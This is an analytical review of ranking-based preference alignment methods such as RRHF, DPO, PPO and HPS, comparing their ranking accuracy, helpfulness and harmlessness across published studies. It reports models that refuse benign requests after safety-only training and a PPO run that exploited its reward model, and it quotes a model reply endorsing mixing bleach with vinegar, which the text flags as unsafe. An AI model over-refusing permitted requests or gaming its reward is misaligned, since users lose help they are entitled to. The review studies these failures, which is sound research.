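BRIO's results are stronger, but its test was easier. For each news article, Liu and colleagues took the best and worst candidate summaries from BART, the model they started with, and checked whether BART and BRIO each scored the best one higher. BART did so only 54.8% of the time, even though the best summaries averaged 54.0 on single-word ROUGE and the worst averaged 33.5. BRIO did so 79.6% of the time.

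BRIO could usually tell the best candidates from the worst, but its ordering of a full list of 16 was only loosely related to quality. Liu and colleagues compared each model's ordering with the ordering by ROUGE, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On each model's own summaries, the correlation was 0.05 for BART and 0.18 for BRIO. On summaries from another model, PEGASUS, it was 0.12 for BART and 0.28 for BRIO.

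Models trained without a ranking loss can also rank responses to some extent. Before developing AFT, Wang, Li and colleagues used SFT to train four LLaMA models on math problems from GSM8K and commonsense questions from ECQA. For each training question, they sampled three solutions with the right answer and three with a wrong one, then compared the average log-probabilities of the two solutions in each of the nine right-wrong pairs.

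| Model | GSM8K: ranking accuracy | GSM8K: problems solved | ECQA: ranking accuracy | ECQA: questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 68.4% | 36.5% | 61.6% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 71.2% | 40.7% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 72.3% | 42.1% | 61.9% | 72.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.1% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

The correlation between ranking accuracy and task accuracy was 0.93 on GSM8K and 0.98 on ECQA. Wang, Li and colleagues took this as a reason to expect that teaching a model to rank would improve its reasoning.

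Four models are too few to support that conclusion. A standard 95% confidence interval for the GSM8K correlation runs from about −0.3 to above 0.99. On ECQA the interval excludes zero, but the four ranking accuracies span only 0.7 points. The models also belong to one family, and the larger and newer ones are better at most things, so ranking and problem-solving could both improve with general ability even if neither affected the other.

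### The gap from ideal ranking

Chen and colleagues asked how well DPO and PPO could rank responses if training worked perfectly. They counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the preferred response at least as high a total probability as the other, and reported averages separately. They used plain probability instead of DPO's log-ratio because a model samples responses from its own probabilities.

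For a pair in which a share α of raters prefer y⁺, the perfectly trained policy π* satisfies:

π*(y⁺ | x) / π*(y⁻ | x) = [π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model makes the worse response 148 times as likely as the better one, and three of four raters prefer the better one. With β at 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which reverses the order. With β at 1, the factor is 3, and even perfect training leaves the worse response about 49 times as likely as the better one.

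The formula requires several votes per pair, so Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm pairs that four people had judged. They did not know the β used to train every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median ideal accuracy across those values.

| Model | Averages: measured | Averages: ideal | Totals: measured | Totals: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
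| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 points, but they overstate how badly the training methods failed. The ideal is what a policy would score if it were trained on these same pairs with every rater's vote, whereas the developers of these models probably used other data. The gaps therefore reflect both a failure to learn the training pairs and a failure to generalize to new ones.

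### Why DPO rarely reverses an order

Chen and colleagues trained their own GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B models on HH, with three runs each, and tested them on the same pairs used for training. SFT on the preferred replies barely changed ranking accuracy. The loss then fell steadily during DPO, but at the point of lowest validation loss, the models had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the gap on pairs that were already in the right order.

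The reason is that DPO measures progress from the reference model. If c is the reference model's log-probability for the worse response minus that for the better one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when:

DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The table shows this threshold for β = 0.1.

| Reference model's lead for the worse response, c | DPO loss needed to reverse the order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
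| 20 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 |

DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability lead of 20, the loss can fall by three-quarters while the order stays wrong. The gradient also shrinks too early. Once training has closed half of a lead of 100, the pair's gradient weight is below 1% of its maximum, although the worse response is still far ahead. IPO, a variant of DPO, sets a fixed target for how far training should shift the gap between the two responses. If the reference model's lead for the worse response is larger than that target, a policy with zero loss still ranks the pair incorrectly.

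Some of these errors occur only because total log-probability favors shorter replies. In the hardest pair that Chen and colleagues list, a user says he will check a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a total log-probability 457.6 higher. Any sensible chat model would find a stock phrase more likely than one particular long paragraph, so failing to reverse this ranking is not a fault. But length does not explain all the errors, since the same open models ranked only 53% to 54% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly when log-probability was averaged per token.

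### What changes without a reference model

Chen and colleagues list RRHF among the methods meant to produce high ranking accuracy, but they did not train a model with it. Their explanation of DPO's ranking errors does not apply directly to RRHF. RRHF's ranking term for a pair is zero only when the two scores are tied or in the right order, so the threshold is the same for every pair. The term's gradient with respect to the scores also stays at full strength until the order changes, whereas DPO's may be close to zero by then. RRHF also averages over tokens, which makes the initial errors smaller.

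How well the trained model ranks responses still depends on the starting model, because RRHF begins with that model's errors and has a limited number of training steps to correct them. The SFT term can also make these errors harder to correct by raising the probability of worse responses that are similar to the one it trains on.

The available results suggest that RRHF reverses the model's ranking of many responses, both on new HH pairs and on newly sampled solutions in Wang, Li and colleagues' math experiments. Neither study compared RRHF with DPO on the same pairs using the same score, so the size of RRHF's advantage over DPO is unknown.

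### Whether better ranking brings better answers

Chen and colleagues also tracked how often GPT-4 preferred a Pythia 2.8B model's answers to those of its reference model during DPO training. This win rate rose with ranking accuracy at first, but later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They saw a similar pattern when they varied the weight of the reference model in DPO's loss from zero to twice the usual value. The two measures moved together when the reference model had a strong influence, but diverged in models that had moved far from their starting weights. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the gaps too far damages writing ability acquired in pretraining.

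Experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues with ranked math solutions show the same divergence more sharply. The constrained versions of the ranking loss either stop training from lowering the probability of worse solutions or limit how far it can.

| LLaMA-7B training | Ranking accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.7% | 20.8% |
| RRHF, constrained | 79.9% | 25.5% |
| PRO, constrained | 80.3% | 25.8% |
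| AFT, constrained | 81.4% | 26.1% |
| PRO | 86.6% | 18.7% |
| RRHF | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| AFT, unconstrained | 88.9% | 7.0% |

The models that ranked responses most accurately solved the fewest problems. This undercuts the pilot study's near-perfect correlations, which came from models that all had the same kind of training.

Better ranking can help directly when a developer uses the model's scores to search for an answer. Widening BART's beam search from 4 drafts to 100 lowered its ROUGE score from 44.29 to 42.79, because the search found more summaries that BART scored too highly. The same change raised BRIO's score from 47.78 to 48.23. BRIO's ranking-only version, which could not write summaries, reached 47.28 by choosing among BART's drafts.

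Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, measured both abilities for a new family of losses called f-RPO. Each loss in the family estimates how far the distribution of higher-ranked responses differs from that of lower-ranked ones. One version uses a measure of difference called total variation. For three responses, with A best and C worst, its loss is:

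½ · [−(2/3) · σ(r_A) − (1/9) · σ(r_B) + (7/9) · σ(r_C)]

Training raises A's DPO score, r, lowers C's, and barely changes that of B, which ranks between them. The push on each response weakens as its score moves away from zero in either direction. Another version, based on reverse KL divergence, pushes the lowest-ranked response down with constant strength. It also adds a penalty that grows exponentially as a better response's likelihood falls below its likelihood under the reference model.

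Haldar and colleagues started with pretrained models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. They used 1,675 training prompts with five responses each, ranked by a reward model, and kept only prompts where the rewards were clearly separated. They tested ranking on 369 new prompts by ordering the responses by average log-probability and comparing that order with the reward model's. They tested writing by having GPT-4.1 mini compare each trained model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions with those of its untrained version. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

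| Training | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the right order | Win rate over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 48.6% | – |
| Mallows loss | 0.04 | 51.9% | 58.8% |
| Plackett-Luce loss | 0.05 | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.13 | 55.4% | 81.2% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.15 | 56.6% | 70.1% |

The two f-RPO models were better than the two older methods at both ranking and writing responses. Reverse KL's correlation was about three standard errors higher than total variation's, but its win rate was 11 points lower. Reverse KL's constant push on the worst response may help ranking more than writing, although on Gemma-2-2B it had the higher win rate, at 69.1% to 65.8%.

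The size of the changes is also evidence against a close link between ranking accuracy and win rate. The total-variation model ranked only 55% of pairs correctly, yet the judge preferred its answers 81% of the time. Much of that gain probably came from learning to answer at all. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the untrained model replied with an unrelated question, while both f-RPO models named the Chihuahua. The win rates are not adjusted for length, though the judge was told not to favor longer answers.

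A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked responses much better from the start, with a correlation of 0.44, and training with total variation raised this to 0.49. But the same training slightly lowered how often the model scored the best of the five responses highest, from 29.3% to 28.4%. None of the four methods got above 30.5%. Before Haldar and colleagues filtered the data, always picking the response from their largest generator would have been right 31.8% of the time. For choosing the best of several drafts, these policies would be poor substitutes for the reward model that ranked their training data.

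## Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Three research groups have compared RRHF with SFT and reinforcement learning on the HH dataset, and their results conflict. The table shows average reward-model scores for policies with 7 billion parameters. Each group used a different reward model and scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Model | SFT | RRHF | Reinforcement learning |
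|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Alpaca | −1.46 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Song and colleagues, original pairs | LLaMA | 48.8 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 | 0.532 | 0.523 | 0.718 |

RRHF tied with reinforcement learning in the first study and beat it in the second. In the third, it did much worse than reinforcement learning and no better than SFT.

### The original comparison with PPO

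Yuan and colleagues trained three starting models with each method. The same reward model ranked RRHF's candidates, supplied PPO's reward, and scored the results.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca after SFT on the chosen replies | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |

These RRHF runs used diverse beam search. With top-p sampling, which the PPO runs also used, RRHF raised Alpaca to −0.96. RRHF therefore matched or beat PPO from every starting point. PPO may not have performed at its best, because Yuan and colleagues took its settings from a public code library's example for a different model, while they tried several sampling methods for RRHF.

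The gains are also small. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply that scores 0.15 higher than another should win only 54% of the time.

Human annotators then compared the replies of the RRHF-trained Alpaca with two alternatives, on 100 pairs each.

| Alternative | RRHF preferred | Tie | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH's chosen replies | 59 | 30 | 11 |
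| Alpaca trained with PPO | 27 | 48 | 25 |

The comparison with PPO doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that RRHF outperforms both. With 100 pairs, RRHF's two-point lead has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true difference could be anything from a 12-point lead for PPO to a 16-point lead for RRHF. The annotators also often disagreed. On 30 pairs that all of them labeled, two annotators gave the same label 57.7% of the time on average. In another 26.7%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner, and in 15.6% they picked opposite winners.

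The win over the chosen replies is clear, but Alpaca already scored higher than those replies before any RRHF training. The annotators didn't compare the trained model with the original Alpaca, so the human results don't show that either RRHF or PPO improved it.

RRHF is "comparable to PPO" only in that both methods raised one reward model's score by a similar, modest amount, and a small human test found no clear difference between them. The study reports a single score for all prompts, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

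One of the paper's sample conversations shows why helpfulness and harmlessness need separate scores. The assistant suggests vinegar for whitening clothes, and the user considers adding Clorox, a brand of bleach. The RRHF model's reply endorses this and also suggests baking soda, while the dataset's reply only warns that Clorox is more toxic than vinegar. Yuan and colleagues cite their samples as evidence that RRHF gives more detail, but this reply is more dangerous than the dataset's because bleach and vinegar release chlorine gas when mixed.

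### PRO's results by type of prompt

Song and colleagues reported results for each part of HH separately and graded responses with a reward model they had not used in training. The table shows their results for LLaMA-7B trained on the original pairs. The three helpfulness columns correspond to the dataset's three helpfulness subsets.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, base | Helpfulness, online | Helpfulness, rejection sampling |
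|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 31.7 | 38.9 | 34.9 |
| SFT | 56.0 | 41.4 | 54.1 | 47.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.1 | 42.2 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| RRHF | 54.0 | 48.2 | 56.4 | 52.5 |
| PRO | 63.0 | 48.5 | 59.0 | 53.3 |

RRHF beat SFT on every helpfulness subset, by 2 to 7 points, but trailed it by 2 points on harmlessness. PRO's overall lead over RRHF came mostly from harmlessness, where it was 9 points ahead. The two were almost level on the base helpfulness subset. Reinforcement learning barely differed from SFT on any subset, which suggests the run was poorly tuned. RRHF's lead over it is therefore weak evidence that RRHF is the better method.

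Better candidates raised RRHF's harmlessness score but did not close the gap with the other methods.

| Candidates | SFT on the best response | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.0 | 54.4 | 54.0 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca response added | 59.2 | 63.9 | 54.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT response added | 67.9 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 73.1 |

RRHF had the lowest score of the four methods in every row.

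Song and colleagues attribute PRO's advantage to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. They argue that harmlessness is a matter of style and politeness in most conversations, whereas helpfulness requires specific suggestions and more knowledge of the world than a small model has. Some of their results fit this explanation. Untrained LLaMA scored 51 on harmlessness but only 32 to 39 on helpfulness. With ChatGPT's responses in its training data, the 7-billion-parameter PRO model scored higher than ChatGPT on harmlessness (73.1 to 71.4) but slightly lower on all three helpfulness subsets.

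A polite style does not seem to be enough, since RRHF and DPO should have picked it up from the same pairs, yet both scored below SFT. The SFT term may matter more, because HH's chosen reply to a harmful request is often a poor example to copy. PRO gave its SFT term little weight on the original pairs, and harmlessness rose further when the term was removed, whereas standard RRHF gives it full weight. DPO doesn't fit this explanation either, since it has no SFT term and still scored only 54.4. Its reference model may have kept it close to its starting point.

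Harmlessness must also involve more than style. The reply about bleach was polite but unsafe, and a safe answer would have required some knowledge of chemistry.

Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 and three human annotators compare PRO's replies with HH's chosen replies. Each cell gives the percentages of PRO wins, ties, and losses, in that order.

| Subset | GPT-4 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
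| Harmlessness | 60 / 5 / 35 | 20 / 55 / 25 |
| Helpfulness, base | 77.5 / 0 / 22.5 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Helpfulness, online | 27.5 / 12.5 / 60 | 20 / 50 / 30 |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 55 / 0 / 45 | 30 / 60 / 10 |

"Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment" reports that both humans and GPT-4 significantly favored PRO. This is wrong for the humans, who on average preferred PRO in 22.5% of comparisons and the dataset's chosen reply in 21.25%. The human percentages for each subset are all multiples of 5, which would fit 20 prompts per subset. In that case, PRO won 18 comparisons and lost 17. On harmlessness, where PRO had its largest lead in reward over RRHF and DPO, the annotators slightly preferred the dataset's replies. The test didn't include RRHF.

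### A much wider gap with Llama 2

Xu and colleagues scored their Llama 2 models with a public OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare replies to 100 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training | Against the SFT model | Against HH's chosen replies | Reward |
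|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 29 to 34 | 28 to 39 | 0.523 |
| PRO | 34 to 33 | 37 to 37 | 0.529 |
| DPO | 53 to 16 | 55 to 24 | 0.611 |
| DPO on new responses | 54 to 13 | 55 to 27 | 0.678 |
| PPO | 58 to 13 | 57 to 22 | 0.718 |

The SFT model's reward was 0.532, so neither RRHF nor PRO improved on it. GPT-4's verdicts also showed no improvement from RRHF, which had five fewer wins than the SFT model, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 was instructed to judge only which response was more helpful, so its verdicts don't measure harmlessness.

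The choice of candidates could explain RRHF's poor result, but Xu and colleagues do not report which candidates or settings they used. They call RRHF a "reward-free" method that trains directly on preference or ranking data, which suggests they used only the dataset's two replies to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues usually had a reward model rank six candidates, and when they trained Alpaca on only the dataset's two replies, its reward fell.

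The two DPO rows show how much the choice of candidate responses can matter. DPO trained on the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, scored 0.067 higher than ordinary DPO trained on HH's pairs. RRHF might have gained something similar.

The candidate responses probably don't explain the whole result, however. DPO clearly beat SFT when trained only on HH's pairs, and so did RRHF in Song and colleagues' study. Either RRHF made poor use of the pairs with this model, or its settings were bad.

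PPO's strong result contrasts with the other two studies, where it gained little. Xu and colleagues recommend three additions to PPO: rescaling the advantages, training on large batches and slowly updating the reference model. These helped a great deal on programming problems but hardly at all on HH, where PPO without them already scored 0.706. Doubling the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 had a larger effect, cutting PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, close to DPO's. Training only on prompts from the base helpfulness subset also lowered the score, to 0.602.

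Human raters, four per pair, also preferred PPO to DPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties. But in the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO exploited its reward model so badly that DPO did better. A claim that RRHF matches PPO therefore depends heavily on which PPO run is used for comparison.

### General chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues compared RRHF with SimPO and other methods on newer models, tuning the settings for each method. They started from two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The "Base" versions are pretrained models that they trained with SFT on public chat data, and the "Instruct" versions are the companies' own chat models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

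| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

RRHF improved on the starting model every time, by 3 to 8 points, but trailed DPO by 1.5 to 9 points and SimPO by 7 to 13. The order was much the same on Arena-Hard, except that RRHF beat DPO on Mistral Instruct, 18.1% to 16.3%. On MT-Bench, the scores were too close to separate the methods.

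SimPO uses the same length-normalized score as RRHF, so its higher win rate must come from the rest of the loss. The margin explains part of the gap. Without it, SimPO's win rate fell to 16.8% on Mistral Base and 30.9% on Mistral Instruct, still more than 5 points above RRHF on both. The remaining differences are SimPO's logistic penalty and its lack of an SFT term, so RRHF's hinge and SFT term seem to have reduced its performance somewhat, at least in this setup.

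The absolute numbers are less reliable than the order. *ConfPO* (2025) rescored the models that Meng and colleagues had released and reported win rates on Mistral Instruct of 36.0% for RRHF and 33.6% for SLiC-HF, compared with 25.3% and 24.1% in the original results. Win rates from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable, even for the same benchmark and model.

Every method in this comparison trained on one pair of responses per prompt, so the results don't test RRHF's ability to learn from a longer list of responses. The benchmarks also contain no safety test, so the results cover only helpfulness.

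### When safety and helpfulness move apart

Each pair in HH has a label for only one quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons, has labels for both qualities on every pair and also marks each response as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues used it to test DPO and PPO, but not RRHF. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate models then graded safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's developers.

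| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 |
| DPO, all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds of new responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO, all pairs | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 92.6% | 5.88 |
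| PPO, only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | 94.9% | −8.04 |

Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe made DPO safer and more helpful. Such a pair marks an unsafe response as the better one, so DPO had been learning to favor some unsafe text. PPO became more helpful but somewhat less safe.

When Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs in which both responses were safe, every remaining comparison was about safety. DPO's safety rate rose to 95.8%, but its helpfulness dropped below that of the SFT model. PPO's helpfulness collapsed, and the model often refused to answer. Refusing is always safe, and training only on safety comparisons doesn't reward a model for being helpful. On safety alone, this version of DPO would have ranked well above the more helpful one.

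RRHF would face the same problem, because the ranking causes it. RRHF's SFT term could make it worse if the highest-ranked response on most prompts is a refusal, since the policy would then learn to copy refusals directly.

DPO was also much more sensitive than PPO to the starting model. Starting from a model tuned only on Alpaca's data, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. The rate rose to the 71.8% in the table when the starting model first had a round of SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses. PPO stayed above 99% with both starting models.

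### Hard Preference Sampling

A full ranking has another drawback for safety. If the second-best response contains a little dangerous advice and the third contains more, a ranking loss can teach the model to favor the second. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) object to the Plackett-Luce loss for this reason, and their method, Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), only compares the best response with worse ones. RRHF's pairwise comparisons have the same drawback as the Plackett-Luce loss.

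At each step HPS draws one worse response at random. The chance of drawing response j depends on its reward r:

qⱼ = e^(γ · rⱼ) / Σ e^(γ · rᵢ)

The sum covers every response except the best. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. With γ at 5, HPS compares A with B 82% of the time and with C 18% of the time. With γ at −5, the percentages swap. Zou and colleagues raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model starts with easy comparisons and moves on to hard ones, in which the worse response is almost as good as the best.

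Using a single worse response per step also saves computation. Training took 64 hours, about as long as ordinary pairwise training, while training with the Plackett-Luce loss took 168 hours. Zou and colleagues also prove upper limits on how far a policy trained with each loss can be from the ideal policy. With n responses to each prompt, the limit grows in proportion to n for HPS and to n² for Plackett-Luce. Because these are only upper limits, they don't prove that HPS ends up closer to the ideal policy.

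The experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT. Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They trained one set of models on HH and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers about safety, and graded the results with a different reward model. The table shows the versions of each loss that use DPO's score.

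| Training | Reward, HH | Reward, PKU-SafeRLHF | Margin, HH | Margin, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.425 | 0.406 | – | – |
| Pairwise | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.35 | −5.44 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.430 | 0.412 | −0.80 | −6.85 |
| HPS | 0.430 | 0.407 | 2.72 | −5.36 |

HPS did not improve the reward, and on PKU-SafeRLHF its reward was barely above SFT's. It did better on the margin, which is how much training raised the log-probability of the preferred test response relative to the other one. Zou and colleagues take a larger margin to mean fewer harmful outputs.

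It is doubtful that a lower margin means a more harmful model, because the margin is computed on fixed responses from the dataset, and the model may never write anything like them. The PKU-SafeRLHF results contradict that reading. The SFT model is the reference model, so its margin is zero by definition, and HPS, with a margin of −5.36, would be the more harmful of the two if the reading were right. But with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, HPS beat SFT by 67% to 5%. It also beat pairwise training, by 56% to 11% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 59% to 14% on HH.

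These win rates are the best evidence for HPS, but Zou and colleagues sampled five responses per method and reported the highest-scoring one. That is a poor way to test safety, because a user usually sees only one response. If a model gave a harmful answer 20% of the time, all five samples would be harmful on only about one prompt in 3,000, and the model would look almost perfectly safe.

In a small user study, 20 people rated responses to 30 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. HPS averaged 3.93, pairwise training 3.82, Plackett-Luce 3.69 and SFT 3.63. The raters scored overall quality, so the ratings don't isolate safety. The study didn't include an RRHF baseline or test whether the models refused harmless requests.

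### Refusing harmless requests

A model can lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Detecting this requires testing the model on benign prompts as well as harmful ones.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) measured refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that a model has little reason to refuse. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback refused more of these questions than models trained with the paper's own method, which builds on DPO. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimized for harmlessness.

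The clearest result for a method related to RRHF, in this case DPO, comes from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which studies safety training in Hausa. A model trained with SFT alone wrongly refused 40.5% of benign prompts and gave helpful answers to only 18%. Adding DPO cut the wrong refusals to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The study concludes that the model learned to phrase refusals in fluent Hausa from SFT and learned when to refuse from DPO.

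The paper's explanation is that DPO widens the gap between a preferred refusal and a dispreferred answer. This accounts for the continued refusal of harmful prompts better than for the drop in wrong refusals. Still, the result suggests that training on comparisons can correct the over-refusal that imitation alone creates. RRHF combines both in one loss, so it might avoid some of this over-refusal, or its SFT term might bring it back. None of the studies above tested this.

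*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) shows how helpfulness and harmlessness could be tested together. It averages the success rate of attacks on the model and the rate at which the model refuses benign requests, so lower is better. The average penalizes both extremes, since a model that refuses everything scores 50% (0% attack success and 100% refusal), and so does a model that answers everything. The study applied this test to SFT and reinforcement learning, but not to a ranking loss.

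### Limits of the evaluations

Most of the evidence on RRHF and harmlessness, including the test prompts, comes from HH. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited this dataset and found problems with its quality and with how it defines helpfulness and harmlessness. They showed that these problems can make a trained model's safety behavior differ between demographic groups, which an average reward can't reveal. HH's harmful prompts date from 2022, so they reveal little about attacks that people have developed since. Other evaluations leave out harmlessness. LiPO's comparison used only the helpful part of HH, and Yuan and colleagues tested their chat model Wombat on general questions, though they warned that it could produce unsafe responses.

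The replies in these tests were short. Yuan and colleagues capped the candidates they sampled at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and Song and colleagues set the same limit for test replies. Xu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens. A refusal fits easily into 100 words, but a thorough explanation or a detailed set of dangerous instructions doesn't. The caps therefore hide much of the difference between a very helpful model and a mediocre one, and between a very harmful model and a slightly careless one.

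Automatic graders add errors that are hard to see in an average score. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) found that reward models associated with HH often scored the chosen reply below the rejected one, and used a different dataset and reward model for training. Choosing a more accurate reward model may not solve the problem. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's ranking accuracy is often a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on it will perform, because some ranking errors don't affect reinforcement learning and a few even help it. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually improved the prediction, but it was sometimes still weak.

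AI judges can't replace careful human evaluation either. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 60% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. The judge's prompt also matters. *SimPER* (2025), which uses HH to compare SLiC, DPO, SimPO and other methods on safety, asks GPT-4 which response is more "helpful and harmless". If one response is more helpful and the other less harmful, GPT-4 has to decide which quality matters more.

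Finally, RRHF's harmlessness results come from old, small models. LLaMA, Alpaca and Llama 2 were all released in 2023, and the versions tested have 7 billion parameters. The tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B covered only general chat. A stronger model generates better candidate responses and may already refuse most obvious attacks before training with a ranking loss, so RRHF's gains on helpfulness and its weakness on harmlessness may not carry over.
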